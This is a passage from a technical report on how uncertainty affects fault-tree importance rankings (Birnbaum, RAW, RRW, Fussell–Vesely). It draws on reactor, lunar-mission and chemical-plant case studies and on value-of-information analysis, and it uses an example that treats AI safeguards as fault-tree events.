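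A similar problem affects the bounds on total risk. Ordinary interval arithmetic can give one uncertain quantity two different values in the same calculation. *An Imprecise Fault Tree Approach To Quantifying Reliability Bounds*, a study of corrosion failures, tracked these repeated quantities and obtained a range for system unavailability that was 22.7% narrower.

### What the structure of the tree guarantees

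Some comparisons do not need bounds at all. Take two basic events, i and j, with independent failures and probabilities p and q. Let total risk be

- n if neither has happened
- u if only i has happened
- v if only j has happened
- w if both have happened.

None of these four values depends on p or q. An additional failure never makes the system safer, so n is the lowest and w the highest. Suppose u is at least as high as v whatever the probabilities of the other events are. This holds if, in every minimal cut set that contains j but not i, replacing j with i still leaves a combination that causes the top event. In the seven-component system, component 7 passes this test against component 5, because replacing 5 with 7 in {1, 3, 5, 6} gives a set that includes {1, 3, 7}.

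**Risk reduction worth (RRW).** If i cannot happen, the remaining risk is q·v + (1 − q)·n. If j cannot happen, it is p·u + (1 − p)·n. The second minus the first is

p(u − n) − q(v − n)

This cannot be negative if p ≥ q. Eliminating i then leaves no more risk than eliminating j, so i ranks at least as high on RRW, and on FV when analysts calculate it from the same change in risk.

If p is no higher than q, i ranks at least as high as j on **risk achievement worth (RAW)**. The risk is q·w + (1 − q)·u if i is certain, and p·w + (1 − p)·v if j is certain. The first expression puts at least as much weight on w, the highest of the four values, and the rest on u instead of v.

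The two conditions on p and q are inequalities in opposite directions, but both hold if the events have the same probability. So if i and j are identical components, the one in the more critical position ranks at least as high as the other on both measures, even if nobody knows how often such components fail.

Birnbaum importance needs another condition. The value for i minus the value for j is

(u − v) + (q − p)(w − u − v + n)

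The last bracket is positive if the two failures add more risk together than the sum of what they add separately, as with components that back each other up. Then i ranks at least as high if p is no higher than q. If the bracket is negative, the condition is that p is at least as high as q.

This explains why the Birnbaum order reversed in Hellmich's system that works when at least two of its three components work. All three positions are equivalent, so u equals v, and the bracket is 1 minus twice the third component's failure probability. The bracket changes sign when that probability passes one half.

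Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced the comparison of u with v to study how best to arrange components in a system. Meng (2000), in *Relationships of Fussell–Vesely and Birnbaum importance to structural importance in coherent systems*, connected this comparison to importance measures. Ahmad, Murtza and colleagues (2019), in *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving*, gave a computer-checked proof of Meng's Birnbaum result for events in equivalent positions, including the condition on the bracket. Their conclusion from a railway crossing application, that components with higher failure rates are more critical, is not true in general. For example, R and C occupy equivalent positions in the four-safeguard tree, and C has the higher Birnbaum importance because it is less likely to fail.

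In some systems, the structure puts every component in order. *Stable Coherent Systems* (Iglesias, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) describes "strongly stable" systems, whose components can be listed in a fixed order so that any component can be replaced by any earlier one without stopping the system. Each component's position is then at least as critical as that of any later component. Most fault trees don't put every component in order. In the four-safeguard tree, the test gives no order between R and W, because u, the probability of C, could be higher or lower than v, the probability of M.

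An event that can cause the top event by itself passes the test against every other event, because u is then 1. It is always at the top of a RAW ranking, and it ranks at least as high on RRW as any event that is no more probable. If the tree is right, a developer can therefore identify a single point of failure without estimating any probabilities.

### Possibility theory, belief functions and fuzzy numbers

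An expert may know more than a lower and an upper bound, for example that values in the middle of the range are more plausible than those at its ends. Several methods use this extra information without requiring a probability distribution.

#### Possibility theory

In possibility theory, the expert can supply a most plausible value and outer limits for each input. The most plausible value has a possibility of 1, and possibility falls to 0 at the limits. The analyst picks a level, such as 0.5, takes each input's range of values with at least that possibility, and calculates the resulting range of importance for each event. Repeating this at many levels gives a set of nested ranges for each event.

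In *Component Ranking by Birnbaum Importance in Presence of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Baraldi, Compare and Zio (2013) developed a ranking method based on this theory and applied it to a nuclear plant's auxiliary feedwater system. They warned that neglecting uncertainty can produce a ranking that errs on the unsafe side.

When two results overlap, possibility theory can describe their order with two numbers, possibility and necessity. The possibility of a claim is the possibility of the most possible case in which it is true. Its necessity is 1 minus the possibility that it is false. Suppose each input in the four-safeguard example is most plausible at its median and has limits a factor of ten above and below it, with possibility falling linearly on a logarithmic scale. The claim that C ranks above W on Birnbaum importance then has a possibility of 1 but a necessity of only 0.15. The claim that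 C ranks above M has a necessity of 0.85.

Here, necessity measures how far the ranges can widen before dominance fails. C dominates M until the ranges reach a factor of 7.1 on either side, which is 85% of the way to a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale. This is more informative than a single dominance test at a factor of ten, which would show no order between C and M. But the necessity values depend on the analyst's choice to make possibility fall in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If it falls in a straight line on an ordinary scale instead, the necessity of C above W drops from 0.15 to 0.09, although the expert's three numbers for each input are the same.

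#### Belief functions

Dempster-Shafer theory, also known as the theory of belief functions, assigns weights to ranges that need not be nested. It suits a panel whose members give different intervals. The belief in a claim is the total weight of the ranges in which it must be true, and its plausibility is the total weight of the ranges in which it could be true.

Suppose three experts agree that R is between 0.01 and 0.02. Two of them put M between 0.001 and 0.008, and the third puts it between 0.005 and 0.05. With equal weights, the claim that C ranks above W has a belief of 0.67, because the first two ranges for M lie entirely below the range for R. Its plausibility is 1, because the third expert's range also permits it. The difference of 0.33 is the weight given to the third expert, whose range allows either ranking.

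Curcurù, Galante and La Fata (2016), in *A Dempster-Shafer Theory-Based Approach to Compute the Birnbaum Importance Measure*, start from intervals that experts supply. They obtain an interval for each component's Birnbaum importance, rank the components using plausibility curves, and apply the method to an industrial system. A plausibility curve can show, for each threshold, how much of the evidence is compatible with the importance exceeding it. Ranking by such a curve can favor components with wide ranges. If an expert knows nothing about a component and gives a range from 0 to 1, the plausibility of exceeding any threshold below 1 is 1, so that component goes to the top.

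#### Fuzzy fault trees

Fuzzy fault trees let an expert describe a failure probability as "around 0.3". The analyst turns this into a fuzzy number, a curve that gives each value a degree of membership between 0 and 1. The curve is often a triangle, or a trapezium if several values fit equally well. The arithmetic is the same as in possibility theory. For any result, the analyst finds the combinations of inputs that produce it, scores each combination by its least plausible input, and keeps the highest score.

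*Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* criticises much of the earlier work for lacking rigorous definitions. One common shortcut assumes that the product of two triangular fuzzy numbers is also triangular. The paper gives a counterexample, multiplying a triangle from 1 to 3 with its peak at 2 by one from 3 to 6 with its peak at 4. The product runs from 3 to 18 with its peak at 8, but its sides are curved. At a membership of 0.5, the correct range is 5.25 to 12.5, whereas a triangle would give 5.5 to 13. The paper's own algorithm avoids this error but works only if no event appears on more than one branch of the tree.

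Fuzzy methods are popular where data are scarce, partly because they are convenient. *Interval-Valued Fuzzy Fault Tree Analysis through Qualitative Data Processing* (2024) weights the judgements of several experts and ranks basic events for two shipping accidents (contamination of a chemical cargo and loss of steering). Suresh and colleagues (1996) objected that Monte Carlo simulation adds uncertainty of its own, but the analyst can make that error as small as desired by using more draws. If fuzzy results overlap, the analyst can produce a complete ranking by converting each one to a single number, such as the centre of the area under its curve.

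### The price of a complete order

Each way of turning overlapping ranges into a list depends on an assumption about where in its range the true value lies. For the narrow-and-wide pair, X is between 0.0033 and 0.03 and Y is between 0.00001 and 0.1. With only these bounds, neither dominates. Five simple rules give these results:

| Rule | X | Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.0033 | 0.00001 | X |
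| Upper bound | 0.03 | 0.1 | Y |
| Midpoint | 0.017 | 0.050 | Y |
| Midpoint on a logarithmic scale | 0.01 | 0.001 | X |
| Centre of a fuzzy triangle with its peak at the median | 0.014 | 0.034 | Y |

This is the same disagreement as the one between medians and means, but it arises without anyone having to defend a distribution. The centre of the triangle favours Y for the same reason the mean does. Ranking by upper bounds is a reasonable precaution if a missed threat would be much worse than a wasted improvement. But it rewards overconfidence, because a team could lower its safeguard's rank by stating a narrower range.

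The Bayesian is right that a complete ranking needs an assumption the bounds do not supply, and that a stated distribution is easier to criticise than one implied by a rule for ordering fuzzy numbers. The case for intervals is that they separate the part of the ranking that needs no such assumption from the part that does. An analyst can report the dominances first, then give pairwise probabilities for the other pairs and name the distributions behind them.

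A partial order is sometimes enough for a decision. With an error factor of 3, C, W and R all dominate M on Birnbaum importance, so a developer who can protect only three of the four safeguards from being switched off can leave out M. A developer who can protect only one has to choose between C, W and R on other grounds, such as cost, or collect more data.

The bounds also show how much data a comparison would need. C would dominate W if the upper bound on M fell from 0.015 to 0.0033, the lower bound on R. To establish the new bound on M with 95% confidence, the developer would have to stage about 900 thefts and detect every one.

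## How much have rankings moved in real risk models?

How much uncertainty changes a ranking in practice depends on how close the components of real systems are in importance. Two published risk models, one of a reactor accident and one of a mission to the Moon, give some idea. A European exercise in which seven teams analysed the same chemical plant shows how much competent analysts disagree, which neither model covers.

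### A loss-of-coolant accident at a research reactor

*Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* covers one accident scenario at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, a large loss of cooling water. To prevent core damage, the scram system must shut the reactor down and the firewater injection system must also work. The model has 44 basic events and 289 minimal cut sets. Borgonovo gave every basic event an error factor of 10 and drew 4,096 sets of probabilities.

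In the RAW ranking, eleven events tied for first place in every draw, and the events at the bottom never rose above any others. The middle of the ranking was less stable. For example, events 16 to 20 had a 30% chance of outranking events 6 to 9.

Borgonovo attributes the ties to OR gates, but the gates don't explain why no other event overtook the leading group. The most likely reason is that each of the eleven events in the group can cause core damage alone once the coolant is lost, which gives it the highest possible RAW. At least one of them, event 42, belongs to the scram system. Events in the middle of the list probably have backups, so their RAW depends on how likely the backups are to fail. For example, event 18 is the failure of one of three pumps to start, and event 19 is its failure to keep running.

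On FV, no event was certain of its place. Event 22 ranked first at the point estimates, but each of six rivals had between a 28% and a 46% chance of outranking it. Five of the six belong, like event 22, to the group that ties on RAW. Their FV order therefore depends only on their own probabilities, and the pairwise probability formula gives the gap between them:

| Rival | FV rank | Chance of outranking event 22 | Event 22's probability divided by the rival's |
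|---|---|---|---|
| Event 11 | 3 | 46% | 1.2 |
| Event 12 | 5 | 44% | 1.3 |
| Event 5 | 6 | 33% | 2.4 |
| Event 39 | 7 | 30% | 2.8 |
| Event 4 | 10 | 28% | 3.2 |

The first and tenth events on the FV list differ by a factor of only about three, and their order would be 95% secure only with a factor of 26. The top of the list was unstable because its values were close together, as one would expect in a system whose designers have already dealt with the worst weaknesses. Toppila and Salo's heat-removal case, where bounds alone settled few FV comparisons, is consistent with this.

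Borgonovo singles out one pair whose order reversed in most draws. Event 29, in eighth place, outranked event 17, in eleventh, in only 49% of them. This is too close to half to count for much, since sampling error in 4,096 random draws can easily exceed one percentage point. (Elsewhere he reads the same kind of matrix entry the other way round, which would make the figure 51%.)

#### Changes of safety category

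Plants act on categories more often than on exact ranks. In this study an event was of very high significance if its RAW exceeded 10 and its FV exceeded 0.05, high if only one of them did, and low if neither did. At the point estimates, eight events were very high, ten high and 27 low. (These add up to 45, one more than the model contains.)

Only four events stayed in the same category in every draw. For eight events, the most frequent category differed from the one given by the point estimates, and in all eight cases it was lower. Event 23, a typical case, has an FV of 0.062 at the point estimates, just above the threshold, but was below the threshold in 73% of draws.

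The skew of the lognormal distribution probably explains the direction of the changes. The model describes each probability by its mean and error factor, and with an error factor of 10, about 76% of draws lie below the mean. An event whose point estimate is slightly above a threshold will therefore fall below it in most draws. Eight events changed category when each was assigned its most frequent category. When Borgonovo assigned categories by average importance instead, only events 16 and 17 changed, by swapping places, so an analyst who used averages would report that uncertainty hardly mattered.

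The shift is not always downward either. Borgonovo also sorted the model's 31 parameters into categories by FV and the differential importance measure, which is a parameter's share of the change in risk when all parameters change slightly. With a threshold of 0.008 for both measures, the most frequent category for seven parameters was higher than their category at the point estimates.

### A mission to the Moon

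Borgonovo and Smith used a much bigger model, which the Idaho National Laboratory had built for NASA's planned lunar missions. It covers eight mission phases, from launch to the return to Earth, and has 150 fault trees, 872 basic events and about 4,500 minimal cut sets. Only 393 of the basic events affect the risk, and 51 of those are single points of failure.

Borgonovo and Smith ranked events by ordinary RAW and by ERAW, the version that averages over the epistemic uncertainty. The two rankings agreed when all 872 probabilities were independent. Because Borgonovo and Smith considered independence unrealistic for this model, they repeated the calculation with shared uncertainty. The table gives four of the events they list.

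| Basic event | RAW | ERAW, independent | ERAW, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10.595 | 10.518 | 15.927 |
| 17 | 1.524 | 1.520 | 1.788 |
| 4 | 1.0144 | 1.0151 | 1.0090 |
| 2 | 1.0047 | 1.0046 | 1.0070 |

With shared uncertainty, 322 of the 342 active events that were not single points of failure changed rank. The average change was 13 places, though some events moved much further. The 51 single points of failure stayed tied for first.

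The 322 rank changes are less serious than they sound. Thirteen places is about 4% of a list of 342, and many events on that list have values so close to 1 that a change in the third decimal place is enough to move them. Some of the changes may also come from sampling error, which moved event 4 from 1.0144 to 1.0151 in the independent run. Borgonovo and Smith do not give the number of rank changes in that run, which would have shown how many to expect from sampling alone. The change for event 24 is substantial, however. Its ERAW rose by half, so an analyst who had ignored shared uncertainty would have underestimated the effect of its failure.

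These results compare one summary ranking with another. They do not measure the probability that one event outranks another in a given draw. Two events could keep the same order on both RAW and ERAW and still change places in nearly half of the draws.

The part of the ranking that did not move was still useful. Borgonovo and Smith counted the single points of failure in each of the 13 systems to show designers where a backup would help most. The crew module in orbit and the environmental control system each had three among eight basic events, while the launch abort system had none among 301. A rocket has many single points of failure because every backup adds weight, and they expect fewer in a nuclear plant. The fault tree's structure will therefore usually fix less of the top of a whole plant's RAW ranking than it did here.

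### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Both models start from uncertainties that the analysts chose. The EU-funded ASSURANCE project (1998–2001) directly measured how much analysts disagree. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from research institutes, a university, a consultancy and a regulator analysed the same ammonia storage plant. All had the same documents and could ask the staff questions. Six teams estimated how often each of a common set of accidents would happen. The seventh used no probabilities and counted the independent failures each accident would need.

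The six teams' frequencies differed by up to four orders of magnitude. The project then gave the teams common assumptions about pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and they recalculated. The table covers the eight accidents that all six teams assessed, ranked by each team's frequencies from 1 (most frequent) to 8. Tied accidents share the average place.

| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, first round | Places, first round | Highest ÷ lowest, common assumptions | Places, common assumptions |
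|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 1–6 | 615 | 1 |
| 4-inch transfer pipe breaks | 12 | 1–3 | 19 | 2–7 |
| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 1–6 | 14,000 | 2–7 |
| Feed pipeline leaks badly | 42 | 2–5 | 26 | 4.5–7 |
| Pressurised tank's outlet pipe breaks | 6,800 | 4–7 | 44 | 3–6 |
| 20-inch pipe breaks | 100 | 4–7 | 15 | 3–8 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 4–7 | 33 | 2–7 |
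| Truck tank ruptures | 150 | 8 | 3,100 | 4–8 |

Lauridsen and colleagues reported more agreement on the ranking than their figures support. They concluded that there was "good consensus on the ranking" despite the large differences in frequency, with near-unanimity about the most probable accidents and full agreement about the least probable. But in the first round, four teams ranked the ship arm first and another ranked it sixth of these eight. One team also gave a 10-inch pipe break, which is not in the table, a lower frequency than the truck tank rupture, which every team had supposedly ranked last.

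The average Spearman coefficient between two teams' first-round rankings of the eight accidents is 0.62, and pairs of teams range from 0.24 to 0.98. Much of this agreement comes from the truck tank, and the average for the other seven accidents is 0.42. The teams agreed on order far better than one might expect from frequencies that differed a thousandfold, but their rankings still differed too much for one team's list to substitute for another's.

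Agreement between teams is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some teams used the same sources. Two teams gave the same frequency for the ship arm, 0.00048 a year, because both multiplied the same failure rate by eight ship visits. An error in that rate would make both estimates wrong.

The common assumptions brought most of the frequencies closer together, and all six teams now put the ship arm first. Yet the average Spearman coefficient fell to 0.51, largely because one team's estimate for the truck tank rose more than 600-fold. Without that team, the average hardly changed, from 0.72 to 0.70. In the first round, some pipes were 10 metres long and others more than a kilometre, which helped separate their frequencies. Once every pipe was 10 metres long, the teams disagreed less about each frequency, but the frequencies were also closer to one another. One team ended up with the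 same value for every pipe. Better estimates do not make a ranking more secure if they narrow the gaps between items as fast as they reduce the uncertainty.

The seventh team's ranking was close to the reverse of the others'. It placed the truck tank rupture among the most likely accidents, because few independent failures had to coincide to cause it, and the ship arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues point out that counting barriers is of little use without judging how good each one is.

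A risk ranking depends on consequences as well as frequency, and the teams disagreed about both. Five teams calculated how far a lethal concentration of ammonia would spread from a ruptured ship's tank and from a ruptured pressurised storage tank. Three calculated much longer distances for the ship's tank, up to 10 kilometres. One calculated 65 metres for the ship's tank and 820 metres for the storage tank, and one found nearly equal distances for the two. The teams disagreed about how much of the ammonia would dissolve in the water.

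### What US guidance asks for

The current revision of the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), keeps the request for sensitivity checks that Borgonovo quoted from the 2002 version. The checks should satisfy plant operators "that data uncertainties do not affect" their component categories. The guide is not binding, and operators can propose another method.

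It sets no test for meeting the request, such as a minimum share of draws in which a component must keep its category. Taken literally, the request would be very hard to meet, since only four of the 44 events at the Advanced Test Reactor never changed category. If the point-estimate category only had to be the most frequent one, all but eight events would pass.

The NRC's guide is more specific about other influences on a ranking. The cut sets that remain after truncation should cover at least 95% of the core damage frequency. Analysts can check how the categories change when the model gives operators no credit for recovering from a failure. The guide also says that importance thresholds should vary with a plant's total risk, which answers part of the advisory committee's complaint about arbitrary cut-offs. The NRC prefers that analysts avoid importance measures where possible and recalculate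 the risk with the proposed change included.

The NRC lecture slides describe importance measures as one-at-a-time sensitivity calculations and note that analysts do not routinely use more advanced tools. A common check in the US procedure for sorting components raises every human-error probability to its 95th percentile. This can show whether human errors as a group matter more than equipment, but it reveals little about how two human errors rank against each other, because it raises both.

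The request may change. A September 2026 letter on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) describes a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules that covers 71 guidance documents.

### Larger uncertainties

Nuclear analysts can often estimate failure rates from recorded failures. The NRC slides list 225 failures in about 60 million hours for pumps that normally run, which determines the failure rate to within about 12%. Even for service water pumps, with only 2 failures in 16 million hours, the 90% interval runs from about a sixth of the estimate to three times it. An error factor of 10 assumes more uncertainty than either of these estimates has, though it is modest for something nobody has tested.

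The spread between the ASSURANCE teams' estimates can be roughly expressed as an error factor. If six estimates come from one lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the ratio of highest to lowest averages about 2.5 sigma. The typical spread in the first round then corresponds to an error factor of about 23, and the typical spread after the common assumptions to about 11. For the truck arm it is several hundred. These were ordinary pipes, tanks and hoses with published failure rates. Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an earlier European exercise in which the teams' stated error ranges were much narrower than the spread between teams.

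Raising every error factor in the Advanced Test Reactor study from 10 to 100 would increase event 4's chance of outranking event 22 from 28% to about 38%. The events ranked highest by RAW would stay there if each is enough to cause core damage. But this calculation keeps all the error factors equal, as the study did, so it leaves out the reversals that occur when one event's probability is much more uncertain than another's. The study also covers only one accident sequence, not a whole plant. The lunar model uses different distributions for different events, some from data and some from expert opinion, but its published results compare only two averages.

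None of the cases compares a ranking with the true order. The results from the two models show what the stated uncertainties imply. The results from the seven teams show how much the teams disagreed, but this does not measure their error, because they could all be wrong in the same way.

In the ASSURANCE project, one team's guesses about a truck unloading arm changed its ranking of eight accidents. The team had a published rate for mechanical rupture of the arm, about one in a million a year. It found no data for other causes, such as the truck moving by accident or someone connecting a flange badly, so it estimated their rates by judgement. Its total came to 0.0037 a year, nearly all of it from those estimates. The accident ranked second on the team's list, but would have ranked seventh on the published rate alone.

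## What does acting on a wrong ranking cost?

A wrong ranking does harm only when someone acts on it. If a manager spends the safety budget on one basic event and another turns out to matter more, the loss is the extra risk that the same money could have removed if spent on the other event. This loss depends on how far apart the two events are in importance when the order is wrong, as well as on how often it is wrong, and the pairwise probability measures only the latter.

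### Cheap and expensive reversals

Suppose a manager can eliminate one of two events, either of which alone causes the top event, and picks the one more probable in most draws. In one pair, the median probabilities are close, at 0.010 and 0.009, and both events have an error factor of 1.2. The other is the narrow-and-wide pair, X (median 0.01, error factor 3) and Y (median 0.001, error factor 100), again with values capped at 1.

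| | Close pair | Narrow-and-wide pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the manager picks the less important event | 25% | 21% |
| Average risk left in place by a wrong pick | 0.0009 | 0.10 |
| Expected loss (the product of the two) | 0.0002 | 0.022 |

The manager is wrong slightly less often with the narrow-and-wide pair, but the expected loss is about a hundred times larger.

Two events often change places in the ranking because they are nearly equal in importance, and it then makes little difference which one the manager eliminates.

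But this argument holds only if the true values are close, and close estimates do not guarantee that. In the Advanced Test Reactor model, event 22 ranked first on FV, and its estimated probability was only 1.2 times that of event 11. With an error factor of 10, either true value could easily be several times its estimate. If a manager could learn both true values before choosing which event to eliminate, the expected risk removed would be 54% higher than from always eliminating event 22. If the choice were instead between event 22 and event 4, whose estimate is 3.2 times lower, the gain would be only 15%. So when the uncertainty is wide, better information helps most with near-ties.

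### The value of knowing the true values

An analyst can avoid part of the loss without new data by ranking X and Y on expected risk removed (0.012 for X and 0.025 for Y) rather than on pairwise probability. A manager who eliminates X instead of Y gives up the difference, about 0.013.

Avoiding the rest of the loss takes knowledge that nobody has yet. The expected value of perfect information is the expected result of choosing with full knowledge, minus the expected result of the best choice without it. For X and Y:

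1. Without more information, the manager eliminates Y. Full knowledge changes the choice only when X is larger, and the gain is then X − Y. (The chance that both events happen cancels out of this difference.)
2. The expected value of perfect information is therefore the average of X − Y over all draws, counting a draw as zero when Y is larger.
3. For lognormal variables, this average is the mean of X times Φ((ln k + sigma_X²) / s), minus the uncapped mean of Y times Φ((ln k − sigma_Y²) / s). Here k is 10, the ratio of the medians, and s is 2.88, the standard deviation of ln X − ln Y. The cap on Y makes no difference because it almost never applies when X is larger.
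4. The result is 0.0125 × 0.830 − 0.0503 × 0.0272, or about 0.009.

The averages confirm this. X exceeds Y in 79% of draws, by an average of 0.0114, which adds 0.009 to the mean of X minus Y. Y exceeds X in the other 21%, by an average of 0.104, which subtracts 0.022. The net difference of 0.013 in Y's favor matches the difference between the two means.

If the accident would cost $100 million, eliminating Y instead of X is worth $1.3 million on average. Perfect knowledge of both probabilities is worth another $0.9 million, which is the most any study of X and Y could be worth for this decision.

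Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, argued that the probability of a changed decision can "dramatically" overstate how sensitive a decision is, because the change in payoff is often small. The value of information is that probability multiplied by the average gain when the decision changes.

Felli and Hazen gave a medical example in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999). An earlier analysis of treatments for a throat cancer had recommended surgery followed by radiation, with an expected 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival, and had described the choice as sensitive to five inputs. They calculated that perfect information about any one of the five would add less than 1.2% to the 108 weeks. The most valuable single input to know, the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, was not among the five. Perfect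 information about all the inputs together would add about six weeks. Felli and Hazen had to choose the input distributions themselves from the ranges in the earlier analysis, so the exact gains are uncertain.

Learning one input can also be worth more than learning another that is about as likely to change the decision. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three protection systems of different strength and cost. Learning a parameter of the future load would change the choice of system with probability 0.37 and is worth €336,000. Learning the strength of the cheapest system would change the choice with probability 0.36 and is worth €459,000.

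*Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty* describes two sets of curves that health economists can plot, one for the probability that each treatment is the best and one for the expected loss from choosing it. A risk analyst could similarly print the expected loss next to each pairwise probability.

### Decisions with a risk limit

Many safety decisions compare total risk with a limit instead of choosing between two events. A regulator might license a plant only if the risk is below one in 100,000. Borgonovo and Cillo (2017), in *Deciding with Thresholds*, point out that RAW and RRW do not reveal whether an event could change such a decision. They propose a measure called decision worth, which combines both with the limit. If total risk is T, the limit is L and the event's probability is p, it can be written as

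decision worth = min(T, L) − p × min(RAW × T, L) − (1 − p) × min(T / RRW, L)

where min means the smaller of the two values. Rejecting the system counts as accepting a risk of exactly L.

In the four-safeguard example, total risk is 0.000021, which exceeds a limit of 0.00001. R and C (refusal training and the classifier) each have a decision worth of about 0.000009, because total risk would fall to 0.000001 if either could not fail. W and M (the theft defences and theft detection) have a decision worth of zero, because perfect theft defences would still leave the risk at twice the limit. Borgonovo and Cillo found a similar case in the Advanced Test Reactor model. With a limit below the calculated risk, only the failure of one pump had any decision worth, and the design would have been acceptable only if that pump were perfectly reliable.

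Decision worth is the value of learning whether an event will happen, which nobody can know in advance if the failure is random. A developer deciding what to study needs the value of learning the event's probability. For this, Borgonovo and Cillo's indifference probability is more useful. It is the value of p at which total risk equals the limit:

indifference probability = (L − T / RRW) / (RAW × T − T / RRW)

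With a limit of 0.0001, the four-safeguard system passes. The indifference probability is 0.0099 for C, about five times its median, and 0.016 for W, 80 times its median. If both have an error factor of 10, C has about a 13% chance of exceeding its indifference probability, but W has only a 0.1% chance. So the developer has a reason to test the classifier before approving the system, but little reason to test the theft defences for this decision.

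Costs can also set the limit. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, consider a structure whose failure would cost 100 million and whose replacement would cost 1 million. Replacement is worthwhile if the failure probability exceeds 1%. The structure's estimated failure probability is 0.74%, so the owner should keep it, and a measurement has value only if it could raise the estimate above 1%. If the measurement raised it to 2%, replacing the structure would save an expected 1 million.

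### The optimizer's curse

Even when a ranking is correct, the top item's importance can be overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate has, on average, a true value below that estimate. This holds even when every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to come first if its error is positive.

One of their examples, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, has three options whose true values are all zero. The estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest estimate averages 0.85. The table shows what happens when the true values are further apart. The middle two columns come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, because the overestimates in the original were too low. The last column multiplies the chance of a wrong choice by the gap, since a wrong choice loses at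 least that much value.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average overestimate of the option picked | Average loss from wrong picks, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.06 |

With no gap, two thirds of the picks are "wrong" but cause no loss. The loss is larger at a gap of 1, where mistakes are still common and have real consequences. It falls at larger gaps because the errors in this example are normal and equal in size, which makes large mistakes rare. The narrow-and-wide pair doesn't meet those conditions, so large mistakes may not be rare there.

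*The optimizer's curse (2026)*, a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. The top-ranked item may still be the best choice, but its benefit will usually be smaller than estimated. Suppose ten basic events each have a true probability of 0.001, and an analyst estimates each one with an error factor of 3. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.0027, or 0.008 if the error factor is 10. A manager who compares the cost of eliminating that event with its estimated benefit could therefore spend far too much.

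Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the typical value for similar items. The less reliable the estimate, the further it moves. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the order usually stays the same, but otherwise it can change. For example, suppose one kind of safeguard has a median failure probability of 0.001, and the true values for individual safeguards vary around it with an error factor of 10. Tests put safeguard A at 0.01 with an error factor of 3, and an expert guesses 0.02 for safeguard B with an error factor of 30. After the correction, A has a mean of 0.0078 and B has a mean of 0.0050, so A moves ahead of B.

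If Y's distribution is one expert's raw guess, the same correction could bring Y's mean below X's and reverse the choice between them. If the distribution already accounts for what is known about similar events, its mean needs no further correction.

### Which probability to study next

A manager who can pay for more data before choosing between X and Y should compare how much each study would increase the expected risk reduction. In the table, a trial is one opportunity for Y to happen.

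| What the manager learns | Chance that the choice switches to X | Added risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| X's exact probability | 8% | 0.0008 |
| Y's exact probability | 82% | 0.0088 |
| Results of 100 trials of Y | 83% | 0.0084 |
| Both exact probabilities | 79% | 0.0090 |

Studying Y is worth about ten times as much as studying X. The manager can run 100 trials, then eliminate X if Y happens at most once and eliminate Y otherwise. This rule captures 93% of the value of knowing both probabilities exactly.

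The calculation requires a specific decision. When analysts don't have one, they often rank inputs by how much they add to the uncertainty in total risk. Sakurahara, Reihani and colleagues (2014), in *Analyzing Importance Measure Methodologies for Integrated Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, distinguish such measures from FV and RAW, which rank contributions to risk itself. Three of them are:

- **The first-order Sobol index**, a variance-based measure. It is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the input.
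- **Borgonovo's delta.** The analyst plots the output's probability density before and after fixing the input at one value and takes half the area between the two curves. Delta is the average of this over all values of the input, and it lies between 0 and 1.
- **The Wasserstein measure**, which Narukawa, Guichard and Takata presented in July 2026. It is based on how far probability has to move along the output scale to turn one distribution into the other.

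The measures often agree. In *A new moment-independent uncertainty importance measure based on cumulative residual entropy*, Chen and Li (2024) compared the Sobol index and delta on a risk model with seven lognormal inputs and got the same order from both. In their model of bearing life, however, the Sobol index ranked lubricant viscosity above contamination (0.47 against 0.39), while delta ranked contamination first (0.27 against 0.23). Contamination had a lower Sobol index because fixing its level left bearing life with a highly skewed distribution that still had a large variance.

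Delta has a different weakness. Once two distributions hardly overlap, it changes little as they move further apart, which is a drawback if the manager cares about how bad the risk could be. Narukawa and colleagues shifted a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and compared how the measures responded. When the shift increased from 5 to 10, the Wasserstein distance also doubled from 5 to 10, but delta rose only from 0.988 to above 0.999. However, they tested their measure only on distributions they had chosen, not on a fault tree.

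None of the three accounts for the decision, except in special cases. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou show that the Sobol index matches the value of information if the loss grows with the square of the error. Such a loss suits someone who has to match a quantity as closely as possible, but not someone choosing which event to eliminate.

An input can therefore account for most of the total uncertainty without affecting the choice. Suppose X and Y are both proportional to the number of attacks per year, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. Learning that number would make total risk much less uncertain, but it would multiply X and Y by the same factor, so their order would not change.

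Straub and colleagues report a case in which planners in Switzerland compared three sites for a nuclear waste repository. One criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The rate of rock uplift accounted for much of the uncertainty at every site, but the same site had the lowest probability whatever the rate was, so learning the rate had no value for choosing a site on that criterion. The same was true of every other uncertain input, so the planners had no reason to collect more data for that comparison.

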